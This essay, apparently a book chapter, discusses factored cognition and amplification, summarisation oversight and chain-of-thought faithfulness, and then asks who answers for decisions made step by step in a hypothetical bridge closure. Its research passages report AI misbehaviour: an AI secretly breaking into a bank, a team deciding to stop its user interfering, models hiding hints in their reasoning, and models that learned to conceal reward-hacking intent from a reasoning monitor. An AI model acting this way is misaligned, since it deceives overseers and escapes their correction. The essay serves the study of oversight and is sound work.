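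In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai argued that splitting work into such small pieces loses knowledge that people have but can't put into words. A translator who reads a whole sentence draws on years of experience that she couldn't write down as rules, and a team can't use that experience if each worker sees only two or three words. A worker who sees only the French word "avocat" can't tell whether it means a lawyer or an avocado. The team could add a rule to look for "court" nearby, then another rule for the next ambiguous word, but it would be translating by rule and nobody on the team would have read the text. Dai also expected the workers to be too literal, because people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice that a phrase is ambiguous.

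He worried more about helpfulness than about translation. Someone who wants to help a user forms a picture of that person and uses it to interpret their requests. People do this without knowing how, so a team working in tiny pieces might lose this ability too.

Christiano accepted that the team would lose some abilities and suggested that it learn to use outside help, such as human translators. Dai replied that this only moves the problem. If the team learns from outside experts in large chunks, somebody may corrupt the experts, and if it learns in small chunks, it again misses much of what they know. He also called workers who follow rules on tiny inputs "human transistors" and asked why one wouldn't simply program a computer with the rules. Christiano answered that a correct set of rules might take impossibly long to run, and that amplification could turn it into something fast enough to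 use. He added that even people who see very little can do more than any program that could be written by hand.

Researchers could prepare a manual for the workers and test how people apply it. Much of the understanding would then belong to the manual's writers, who could explain a rule that the worker following it could not. Dai objected that this gives up a reason people had been hopeful about the plan, that AI would learn how people reason. Researchers would again have to find and solve every important problem of reasoning before building the system.

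The limit on reading also conflicts with universality. If workers may see only a few words, the team can't use knowledge that people can get only by reading a lot, so from an ordinary person's point of view it no longer knows everything that person knows. Christiano thought a weaker guarantee might still be good enough. For example, if you learned that a version of you who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to turn out well, he thought you should be pretty happy with that result, even though the AI might still cause a chemical accident that a chemist would have seen coming.

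### Can the whole be trying to help?

Dai gave an example of what a literal-minded team might do. A user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI breaks into a bank without leaving a trace because it doesn't know the user would consider this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence, and a fairly easy one to avoid. He said the AI would be incorrigible, meaning that it resists correction, if it had hidden the break-in because it knew the user would otherwise have corrected it. He uses "aligned" more broadly, for any AI that is trying to do what its user wants. Such an AI can make mistakes, including terrible ones.

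On this view, the team can misunderstand a lot and still be trying to help. If it is also careful to keep the user informed and in control, the user can correct many of its mistakes. The mayor might then trust the team for its intentions, as a patient trusts a surgeon.

The way the team divides questions can undermine this. Suppose a worker splits "What should I do for the user?" into "What does the user want?" and "What is the best way to achieve that?" Both questions seem sensible, but the answer to the first will be slightly wrong, and a team that pursues it single-mindedly may conclude that it should stop the user from interfering. Christiano said that the team should ask for the fastest way to make the user toast while keeping the user in control, or for the pros and cons along with the method, and never just for the fastest way.

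A giant organisation made of aligned agents can also be unaligned, as Christiano accepted in his exchange with Dai. Eliezer Yudkowsky had pressed this point in a 2018 exchange with Christiano that MIRI, the AI safety institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published on its website. He used the example of Searle's Chinese room. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man inside does not, so he can't make it order the food he likes. Yudkowsky argued that a large team that understands something its members don't would likewise not inherit their good intentions.

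Christiano replied that systems become harmful when something in them optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to build weak agents without such a process and combine them without introducing one, rather than rely on good intentions adding up. Yudkowsky's objection seems right about what the members can vouch for. The man in the room can follow every rule carefully and with good motives, but he can't tell whether the replies are kind.

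### Does the crew know where the ship is?

Yudkowsky assumed that the room as a whole understands Chinese. This is the systems reply to Searle, who rejected it. Searle said the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The man would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply answer that he would have two sets of abilities that don't connect, so he could discuss the conversation in Chinese but not in English.

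The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a real system of this kind for *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). On a large US Navy ship near the coast, sailors on each side sighted landmarks and telephoned the compass direction of each to a colleague, who wrote them down. Another sailor drew the directions as lines on a chart, and the lines crossed at the ship's position. The team repeated this every few minutes. Hutchins argued that the team, together with its charts and instruments, had abilities that none of its members had alone.

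His best evidence came from the time the ship's main compass failed as it was entering harbour. The team had to correct every reading from a magnetic compass by hand, and the sailors kept changing who did which part of the calculation. After dozens of sightings, they settled into an efficient arrangement that nobody had planned.

The navigation team nevertheless differs from a tree with limited context. Sailors moved up from taking sightings to working on the chart, so senior members knew the junior jobs and could spot a strange reading. They also heard one another on the telephone line. The sailor at the chart could see why three lines fix a position, and the charts contained the work of surveyors and mathematicians who had understood a great deal. So the crew is a good example of a group doing more than any member could, but a weaker example of a group understanding something that no member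 understands.

A sceptic could add that producing a position doesn't require understanding it, since a satellite receiver can produce one. The crew did more than that, because it coped with a problem its routine didn't cover. If understanding shows in what someone can do, as the four-part test assumes, a group can have some of it. But this helps the mayor answer the haulier's question at a public meeting only if she can put that question to the group and follow its answer.

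### Judging a summary without reading the book

In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, tried a form of this oversight on novels. They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise passages, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote sample summaries and compared the model's attempts. At the higher levels, they read only the summaries from the level below, so they could judge a summary of a novel without reading the novel.

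To test how well this worked, the researchers had people read whole books and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Summaries written by people averaged about 6. The model's summaries got a 6 roughly 5 per cent of the time and a 5 roughly 15 per cent of the time. They were usually sensible, but most were clearly worse than a person's. The method let people train a model on a task that they had no time to check in full.

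Many of the summaries read like lists of events without a connecting story. The tree can also lose details permanently. If the summary of chapter 2 leaves out a clue that identifies the murderer in chapter 30, no higher summary can include it. A person who compares the final summary with the ones just below it will find nothing wrong. Verroios and Bernstein's second pass down the tree avoided some of this loss.

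Saunders, by then at OpenAI, worked with Wu and others on a remedy in 2022. They trained models to criticise summaries and showed the criticisms to the people judging the summaries, who found about 50 per cent more flaws with this help. They also compared the flaws a model could recognise with those it pointed out, and the results suggested that even large models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their criticisms. Informed oversight has to close this gap, which appeared here without any sign that the models were trying to hide something.

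Many models can now read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need a tree to summarize one, but people still have trouble checking the summaries. In 2024, Yekyung Kim and colleagues asked readers of 26 recent books to check 3,158 claims from models' summaries of them. Most of the false claims concerned events or the state of a character, and readers generally had to reason about the story to see that they were false. None of the models the researchers tried as checkers agreed closely with the human readers, especially on which claims were false. The summaries also left out important parts of the stories and gave too much weight to the endings. These models are old, so the error rates may have changed.

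### Answers without the tree

In Christiano's plan, the mayor would usually talk to the distilled model, which gives the tree's answers without running the steps. If she asks it why the bridge should close, it produces another trained answer. That answer may be a good argument for the closure without describing how the model reached its conclusion.

Dai raised this problem with the translation example. He asked whether a model that learned to translate from a careful team isn't just as opaque as one that learned directly from pairs of translated sentences. Christiano answered that the team's facts and models of the world take the form of large trees of messages. Training compresses these trees, and the trained model works with the compressed version, which an overseer can unpack. The mayor could then unpack the part about the beams and inspect it. However, unpacking shows what information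 the model had available, which may differ from what it used.

She could also have a team work through the bridge question again, step by step, which would give her thirteen new workspaces to question and a useful check on the verdict. If the new tree also recommends closing the bridge, she has one good argument for the closure. She still doesn't know whether the trained model relied on that argument, so she can't tell whether it will be right about the next bridge.

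### When the displayed steps are not the reasoning

Many current models write out steps before they answer. The mayor can read these steps, but they may not be faithful, which is the term researchers use for steps that reflect how the model reached its answer. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether splitting questions makes the steps more faithful. They cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the written steps had probably not produced it. They also added misleading cues to questions, such as a suggestion that a particular option was right.

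The steps were most faithful when the model answered each sub-question without seeing the others. This makes sense because a model that sees a misleading cue while it reasons can write steps that lead to the suggested answer, but a model that sees only a sub-question has no suggested answer to work toward. Limiting context therefore makes the record a better guide to what happened. However, answering the sub-questions separately kept only part of the accuracy gain from ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

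In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with much more training in reasoning. They gave each model questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a longer explanation was not a sign of honesty. Newer models have replaced both of these, and the percentages apply only to this kind of hint.

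A hint makes a question easy enough that the model can use it without writing out its steps. Later in 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made hints harder to exploit, so that the model had to work out how in writing, and its reasoning then showed what it was doing. Models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions written by people. For the mayor, this suggests that written steps are more informative when the problem is too hard to solve without them.

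Training can make a system's explanations less informative. In another 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read the reasoning of a second model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. The first model caught far more of the cheating than a monitor that saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised the second model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and often kept cheating. An overseer who rewards a system for reassuring explanations may therefore get reassuring explanations that hide problems.

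The mayor can test the bridge record without relying on anyone's explanation. She can change Load 2's figure from 100 tonnes to 125, leave everything else alone, and rerun the steps above it. The beams would then exceed the 120 tonnes that the rules require, which removes the main reason for the closure. If the system still recommends closing the bridge, the recommendation did not depend on the beams in the way it appears to in the record, and she can ask why.

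## Can someone who approved every step answer for the decision?

Suppose the city closes the old bridge to lorries, and the order makes no exception for fire engines. One night a fire crew has to take the ring road, arrives seven minutes late, and a man dies. His family wants someone to answer for the closure. Thirteen workers each did one step of the decision. A reviewer paid by the city approved all thirteen, one after another. The mayor read the top worker's three reasons and signed the order.

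### Paying, taking the blame and giving reasons

The family might want compensation, in which case they would ask who is liable, meaning who has to bear a cost or penalty. The law can make the city pay even if nobody who works for it did anything wrong. They might want to know who is to blame, meaning who did wrong without a good excuse. If Load 2 skipped a page of the inspection report out of laziness, Load 2 is to blame for that, however the closure turns out. Or they might want to hear why fire engines had to go round. They would then ask who is answerable for the decision, meaning whom they can properly ask for the reasons and who can give them.

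Philosophers disagree about how separate the kinds of responsibility are. Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) argues that ordinary moral life contains several. People judge someone's character, as when they call him cowardly. They also judge the reasons he acted on, which Shoemaker calls answerability, and they hold him to account, with anger or punishment, when he breaks a basic demand of a relationship. In one example, George gives his wife Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary despite her hints, and she is disappointed. In another, he has several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is answerable for the flowers but accountable for the affairs.

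Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, sees the same responsibility in both cases. George is answerable for the judgements that his conduct reflects, and the affairs reflect worse ones. If Martha lost her temper over the flowers, what George did would be the same, so her anger can't create a new kind of responsibility. Smith leaves legal punishment aside because the law may add its own conditions.

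On Smith's view, a person is responsible for something if it makes sense to ask her to justify it, which excludes things like her height. She need not have thought through her reasons beforehand, as long as she had some and others can reasonably expect her to defend them. Smith drew on T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, although Scanlon later stopped tying moral criticism to a demand for justification.

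It makes sense to ask Load 2 to justify the figure of 100 tonnes but not the closure, because Load 2 never formed a view about the closure. It does make sense to ask the mayor about the closure, but she may have little to say. *Answerability Without Answers* (2014) explains that answering for an action, on this kind of view, means giving reasons that at least claim to justify it. The mayor could say that the procedure had given the right answer for forty bridges. That is a good reason to trust the procedure, but it doesn't tell the family why nobody exempted fire engines. Kiener (2023) describes answerability as covering excuses as well as explanations and justifications, and the mayor's reply works best as an excuse.

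### Tracing a decision back to a person

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask who can be responsible when a machine carries out much of a decision. Their main case is weapons that select their own targets. They argue that keeping a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person might only press a button whenever a light goes on.

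They start from an idea in the philosophy of free will. A drunk driver who causes an accident may be in no state to control the car, but he is still responsible, because he chose to drink when he knew that he would drive. His responsibility traces back to that choice. When machines and many people are involved, the trace may lead to somebody else, such as a designer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system meets both of these conditions:

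- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them, such as blame, because of what the system does.

The same person has to meet both conditions. In the paper's example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one is properly in control of the weapon, even though no one intends to misuse it. The same thing can happen in the city.

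| Person | Understands what the process can do? | Understands that others may blame them for the closure? |
|---|---|---|
| Load 2, who approved one step | No, and doesn't know that anyone is considering a closure | No |
| The reviewer, who approved all thirteen | Mostly: she knows that the workers only answer the questions they are given | Not if she thinks the decision belongs to the mayor |
| The mayor, who signed | Not if she thinks thirteen approvals mean that nothing is missing | Yes |

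The city could fix this by telling the reviewer that she will share responsibility for the order, or by teaching the mayor what the process tends to miss. If the mayor had known that the process covers only the questions somebody wrote down, she might have asked who else uses the bridge, without having to follow Load's arithmetic.

So the tracing condition requires less than understanding the whole decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven repeat a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the laws of war there, whether staff can switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. The general could know all this without being able to explain why the weapon chose a particular target. Being in a position to understand requires even less.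 The mayor could have read the record in an hour, so she may meet that condition without having opened it.

Still, the condition rules out some common excuses. Someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin can't escape responsibility by blaming the coin. A mayor who signs whatever the process recommends, knowing how it works, has made a similar choice. Users have to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, so its designers have to make that check possible. If the reviewer's screen shows one step at a time and never the whole tree, the people who built it share responsibility for what she missed.

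### Many hands

The problem is older than AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought the two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together, both distort responsibility. He wanted to judge each official by what they caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely, and to examine their excuses one by one.

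Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) suggests that describing the failure narrowly makes it easier to find who is responsible. Nobody in the city caused the man's death in any simple way, since there was also a fire. But if the failure is that the order did not exempt fire engines, the search narrows to the top worker, who divided the question, and whoever drafted the order. Thompson is also strict about ignorance as an excuse. A competent official need not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake, but should know which kinds of mistake are common and take precautions. So anyone who runs a divided process should expect the list of questions to leave something out. A review of Thompson's *Restoring Responsibility* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he judges low-level officials by what an average official in their position could have achieved. An average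 worker in Load 2's position could have done nothing about fire engines.

Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that Thompson's phrase covers. In a responsibility void, no one is responsible for an outcome that several people's actions produced together. In fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. A factored process fragments responsibility by design. For example, Load 2 answers for the 100 tonnes and Traffic 1 for the 400 lorries. Step-by-step approval can make it very clear who answers for each of these features, but it risks leaving no one responsible for a feature that belongs to no step, such as the missing exemption.

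Thompson accepts that even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the total can fall short of the harm. He therefore wants organisations to name overseers in advance whose specific job is to watch how the organisation is set up and change it or recommend changes. If the overseers fail, people will know whom to ask. As an example of what goes wrong without this, he cites the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately blamed no individual and wrote sentences such as "information was not shared". Reformers could not tell from this who had failed to share what, or which jobs to redesign.

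For the bridge, the city could name one person to look for what the steps leave out, and let that person hold back an order. The reviewer could do this, but it is a different job from approving thirteen steps, because she would have to spend much of her time on things nobody had submitted for approval.

### Blame without control

Naming someone to answer for a decision risks blaming them unfairly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest human can take the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

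One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Someone had left other valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators could not read the cooling water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. This was understandable given what their instruments showed, but it made the accident much worse. Within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed "human error", although the plant's managers had known about recurring faults and the control room was badly designed.

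Elish makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and then turns to self-driving cars. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since investigators found she had been watching a television programme on her phone. But a person in a crumple zone can be partly at fault and still take an unfair share of the blame compared with the people who designed the system and its safeguards.

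The reviewer is in this position. Her name is on all thirteen steps, so an investigator may conclude that she controlled the result. But she could only accept or reject each step as it came, and could not add a question or stop the order. If she approves hundreds of steps a week, habit weakens her control further. A city could easily use her role to shift blame onto her. Thompson's overseer, by contrast, has the authority, information and time to change what happens.

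### The case for trusting colleagues

The best argument against requiring people to understand the decisions they answer for comes from science. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and teams in several places then analysed millions of pictures. No one could have done the experiment alone, and some of the authors would not have known how the team had arrived at a particular number in the paper.

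Hardwig saw two main options. One is that knowing a result requires having the evidence for it, in which case nobody knows what the paper reports, however good the experiment was. The other is that a person can know something because she has good reason to believe that somebody else has the evidence. Hardwig preferred the second option, and concluded from it that it is often more rational for someone outside a field to accept an expert's judgement than to think the matter through alone.

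This argument is strong when applied to the city. The mayor is not an engineer, and her reading of the inspection report would be less reliable than Load 2's. If she could sign only what she fully understood, she could hardly run a city, and the same rule would make it just as hard to run hospitals, aircraft or tax systems. Refusing to rely on others would not make her decisions more responsible and would probably make them worse.

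Medical journals have a similar rule. Since 2013, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required every author to agree to be "accountable for all aspects of the work". This means ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are properly investigated and resolved, so a statistician doesn't have to be able to defend the surgery. Authors should also be able to say which co-authors are responsible for which other parts, and have confidence in their integrity. The committee's later guidance says that chatbots can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work.

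In 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of the drug hydroxychloroquine in about 96,000 Covid patients, based on data that only one author's company, Surgisphere, could see. When other researchers questioned the figures, the other three authors asked for an independent audit. Surgisphere would not hand over the full data, and the three retracted the paper within two weeks of publication. They should have asked for access before they published. But once challenged, they answered for the paper in the way they still could, by trying to check the data and withdrawing their support when they couldn't.

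Someone who relies on others in this way needs to be able to do four things when challenged:

1. Say whose work each part rests on, and why that person deserves trust.
2. Take an objection to somebody who can assess it, even if it falls between two people's parts.
3. Follow the reply well enough to judge whether it meets the objection.
4. Change or withdraw the decision if no good reply comes.

The physicists could do most of this easily because they had similar training, knew what the experiment was for, and could question each other. Load 2 can't do any of it for the closure. The reviewer can probably do the first three, but she has no power over the order. The mayor has that power, and she can do the rest if she has the record and good advisers. Asking Load 1 would not be enough to answer the haulier's question about single lorries, because Load 1 has the readings but not the safety rule.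 The mayor needs someone like the councillor, who has worked out how the figures fit together.

On this view, the mayor can answer for the closure without passing the four-part test of understanding on the spot, but somebody she can reach must be able to pass it. If nobody can, she has only the process's track record, which can't show whether a new objection is right. It is also a problem if she has to rely on an AI model for this and its explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

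The harder a decision is to reverse, the more the mayor also needs to understand before she signs it. The city can reopen a bridge in an hour, so she can act first and look into objections as they arrive. If she had ordered the bridge's demolition, an excellent answer a week later would be useless. The fire falls between these cases. The city could have changed the order at any time, but nobody raised the question until a man had died.

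### Adding up what employees know

Courts have had to decide whether a company can know something that none of its employees knows. American banks have to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. In the First Circuit case *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer named James McDonough regularly withdrew more than that from one branch. Each time, he handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received the cash all at once. The bank filed no reports until it received a subpoena.

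The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. It acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers who were charged with helping the bank break the law. The trial judge had told the jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew as part of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide their duties into small components and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the total of those components. This is called the collective knowledge doctrine.

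The court was describing something very close to a factored process, and it refused to let the bank benefit from having divided the work. But the conviction required wilfulness as well as combined knowledge, and the jurors could find that the bank had broken the rule wilfully if it had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

Diamantis (2019) writes in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that most federal appeals courts require prosecutors to find one employee who had all the knowledge needed for the conviction. In 2010, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out a finding that the contractor Science Applications International Corporation had knowingly made false claims to the government. The trial judge had let the jury combine what different employees knew, and the appeals court thought this could turn innocent pieces of information into guilty knowledge that no single employee had.

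Diamantis thinks both rules go wrong because they confuse information with knowledge. Suppose you receive $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96. You have enough information to tell whether you have five dollars, but you don't know until you add the amounts and get $4.94. If courts look for a single employee who knows everything, companies can divide the information among employees so that nobody ever knows all of it. Courts that combine what every employee knows treat the company as knowing something that nobody there had worked out. Diamantis proposes asking how much effort the company would have needed to put the information together, and how obvious the result would have been to similar companies.

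This test works well for the bridge. The city's fire service knew that its engines used the bridge, and the council knew about the closure. One phone call would have brought these facts together, and most cities would probably have made it. But it would be much harder to find out that ten studies of the steel had all used the same faulty gauge if nobody had recorded the serial numbers.

The doctrine of collective knowledge helps the family get compensation or a conviction, but it doesn't give them anyone who can explain the closure, because it exists for cases where the knowledge is divided among several people. A court may say that the city knew about the fire engines, but a person still has to answer when the family asks why the city ignored the engines.

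### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts some of these demands into law. It has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many that help to decide about jobs, credit or public benefits. Article 14 requires companies to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

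- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Organisations that use these systems must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

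These duties don't bind anyone yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 report in the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

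Approving every step would not be enough to meet Article 14. If all thirteen steps are right and the closure order still leaves out fire engines, the reviewer has no wrong step to reject. If she can only accept or reject steps, she can't reverse the closure, which is the output that matters. She also needs to know one of the main limitations of the process, which is that it only answers the questions it contains. A better design would show her the whole result with the steps behind it and let her refuse the result without faulting any step.

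Article 14 doesn't require her to be able to explain each decision, though. A mayor who knew the process's weak points, could read its reports and had the power to override them might well satisfy it even if she understood little about this closure. Article 14 resembles the tracing condition in this respect, but the Act is less explicit about whether she must see herself as responsible.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk AI system to make a decision that affects them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article's original start date, 2 August 2026, has passed, but it applies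 only to high-risk systems, so it is doubtful how much anyone can get from it before December 2027.

Suppose a city refuses someone housing benefit after one worker in a tree read her bank statements, another checked her address, and a third joined the results. A record of the approved steps would help the city a great deal in explaining the refusal, since it could say little if a model had returned only "refuse". But to turn the record into an explanation, someone has to pick out the main elements, which means knowing what the refusal depended on most. People who approved the steps separately may not know that. The claimant has a right to an explanation, but the duty to give it falls on the city as an organisation, so no particular official has to understand the case. The Act also doesn't clearly oblige the city to reply if the claimant objects to the explanation. Courts will have to settle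 how much detail is enough.

Article 86 might not help the family of the man who died in the fire, because it excludes AI systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, including road traffic management. If the bridge process is such a system, the overseer's duties under Article 14 would apply once they take effect, but the family and the haulier would have to rely on national law to make the city give its reasons.
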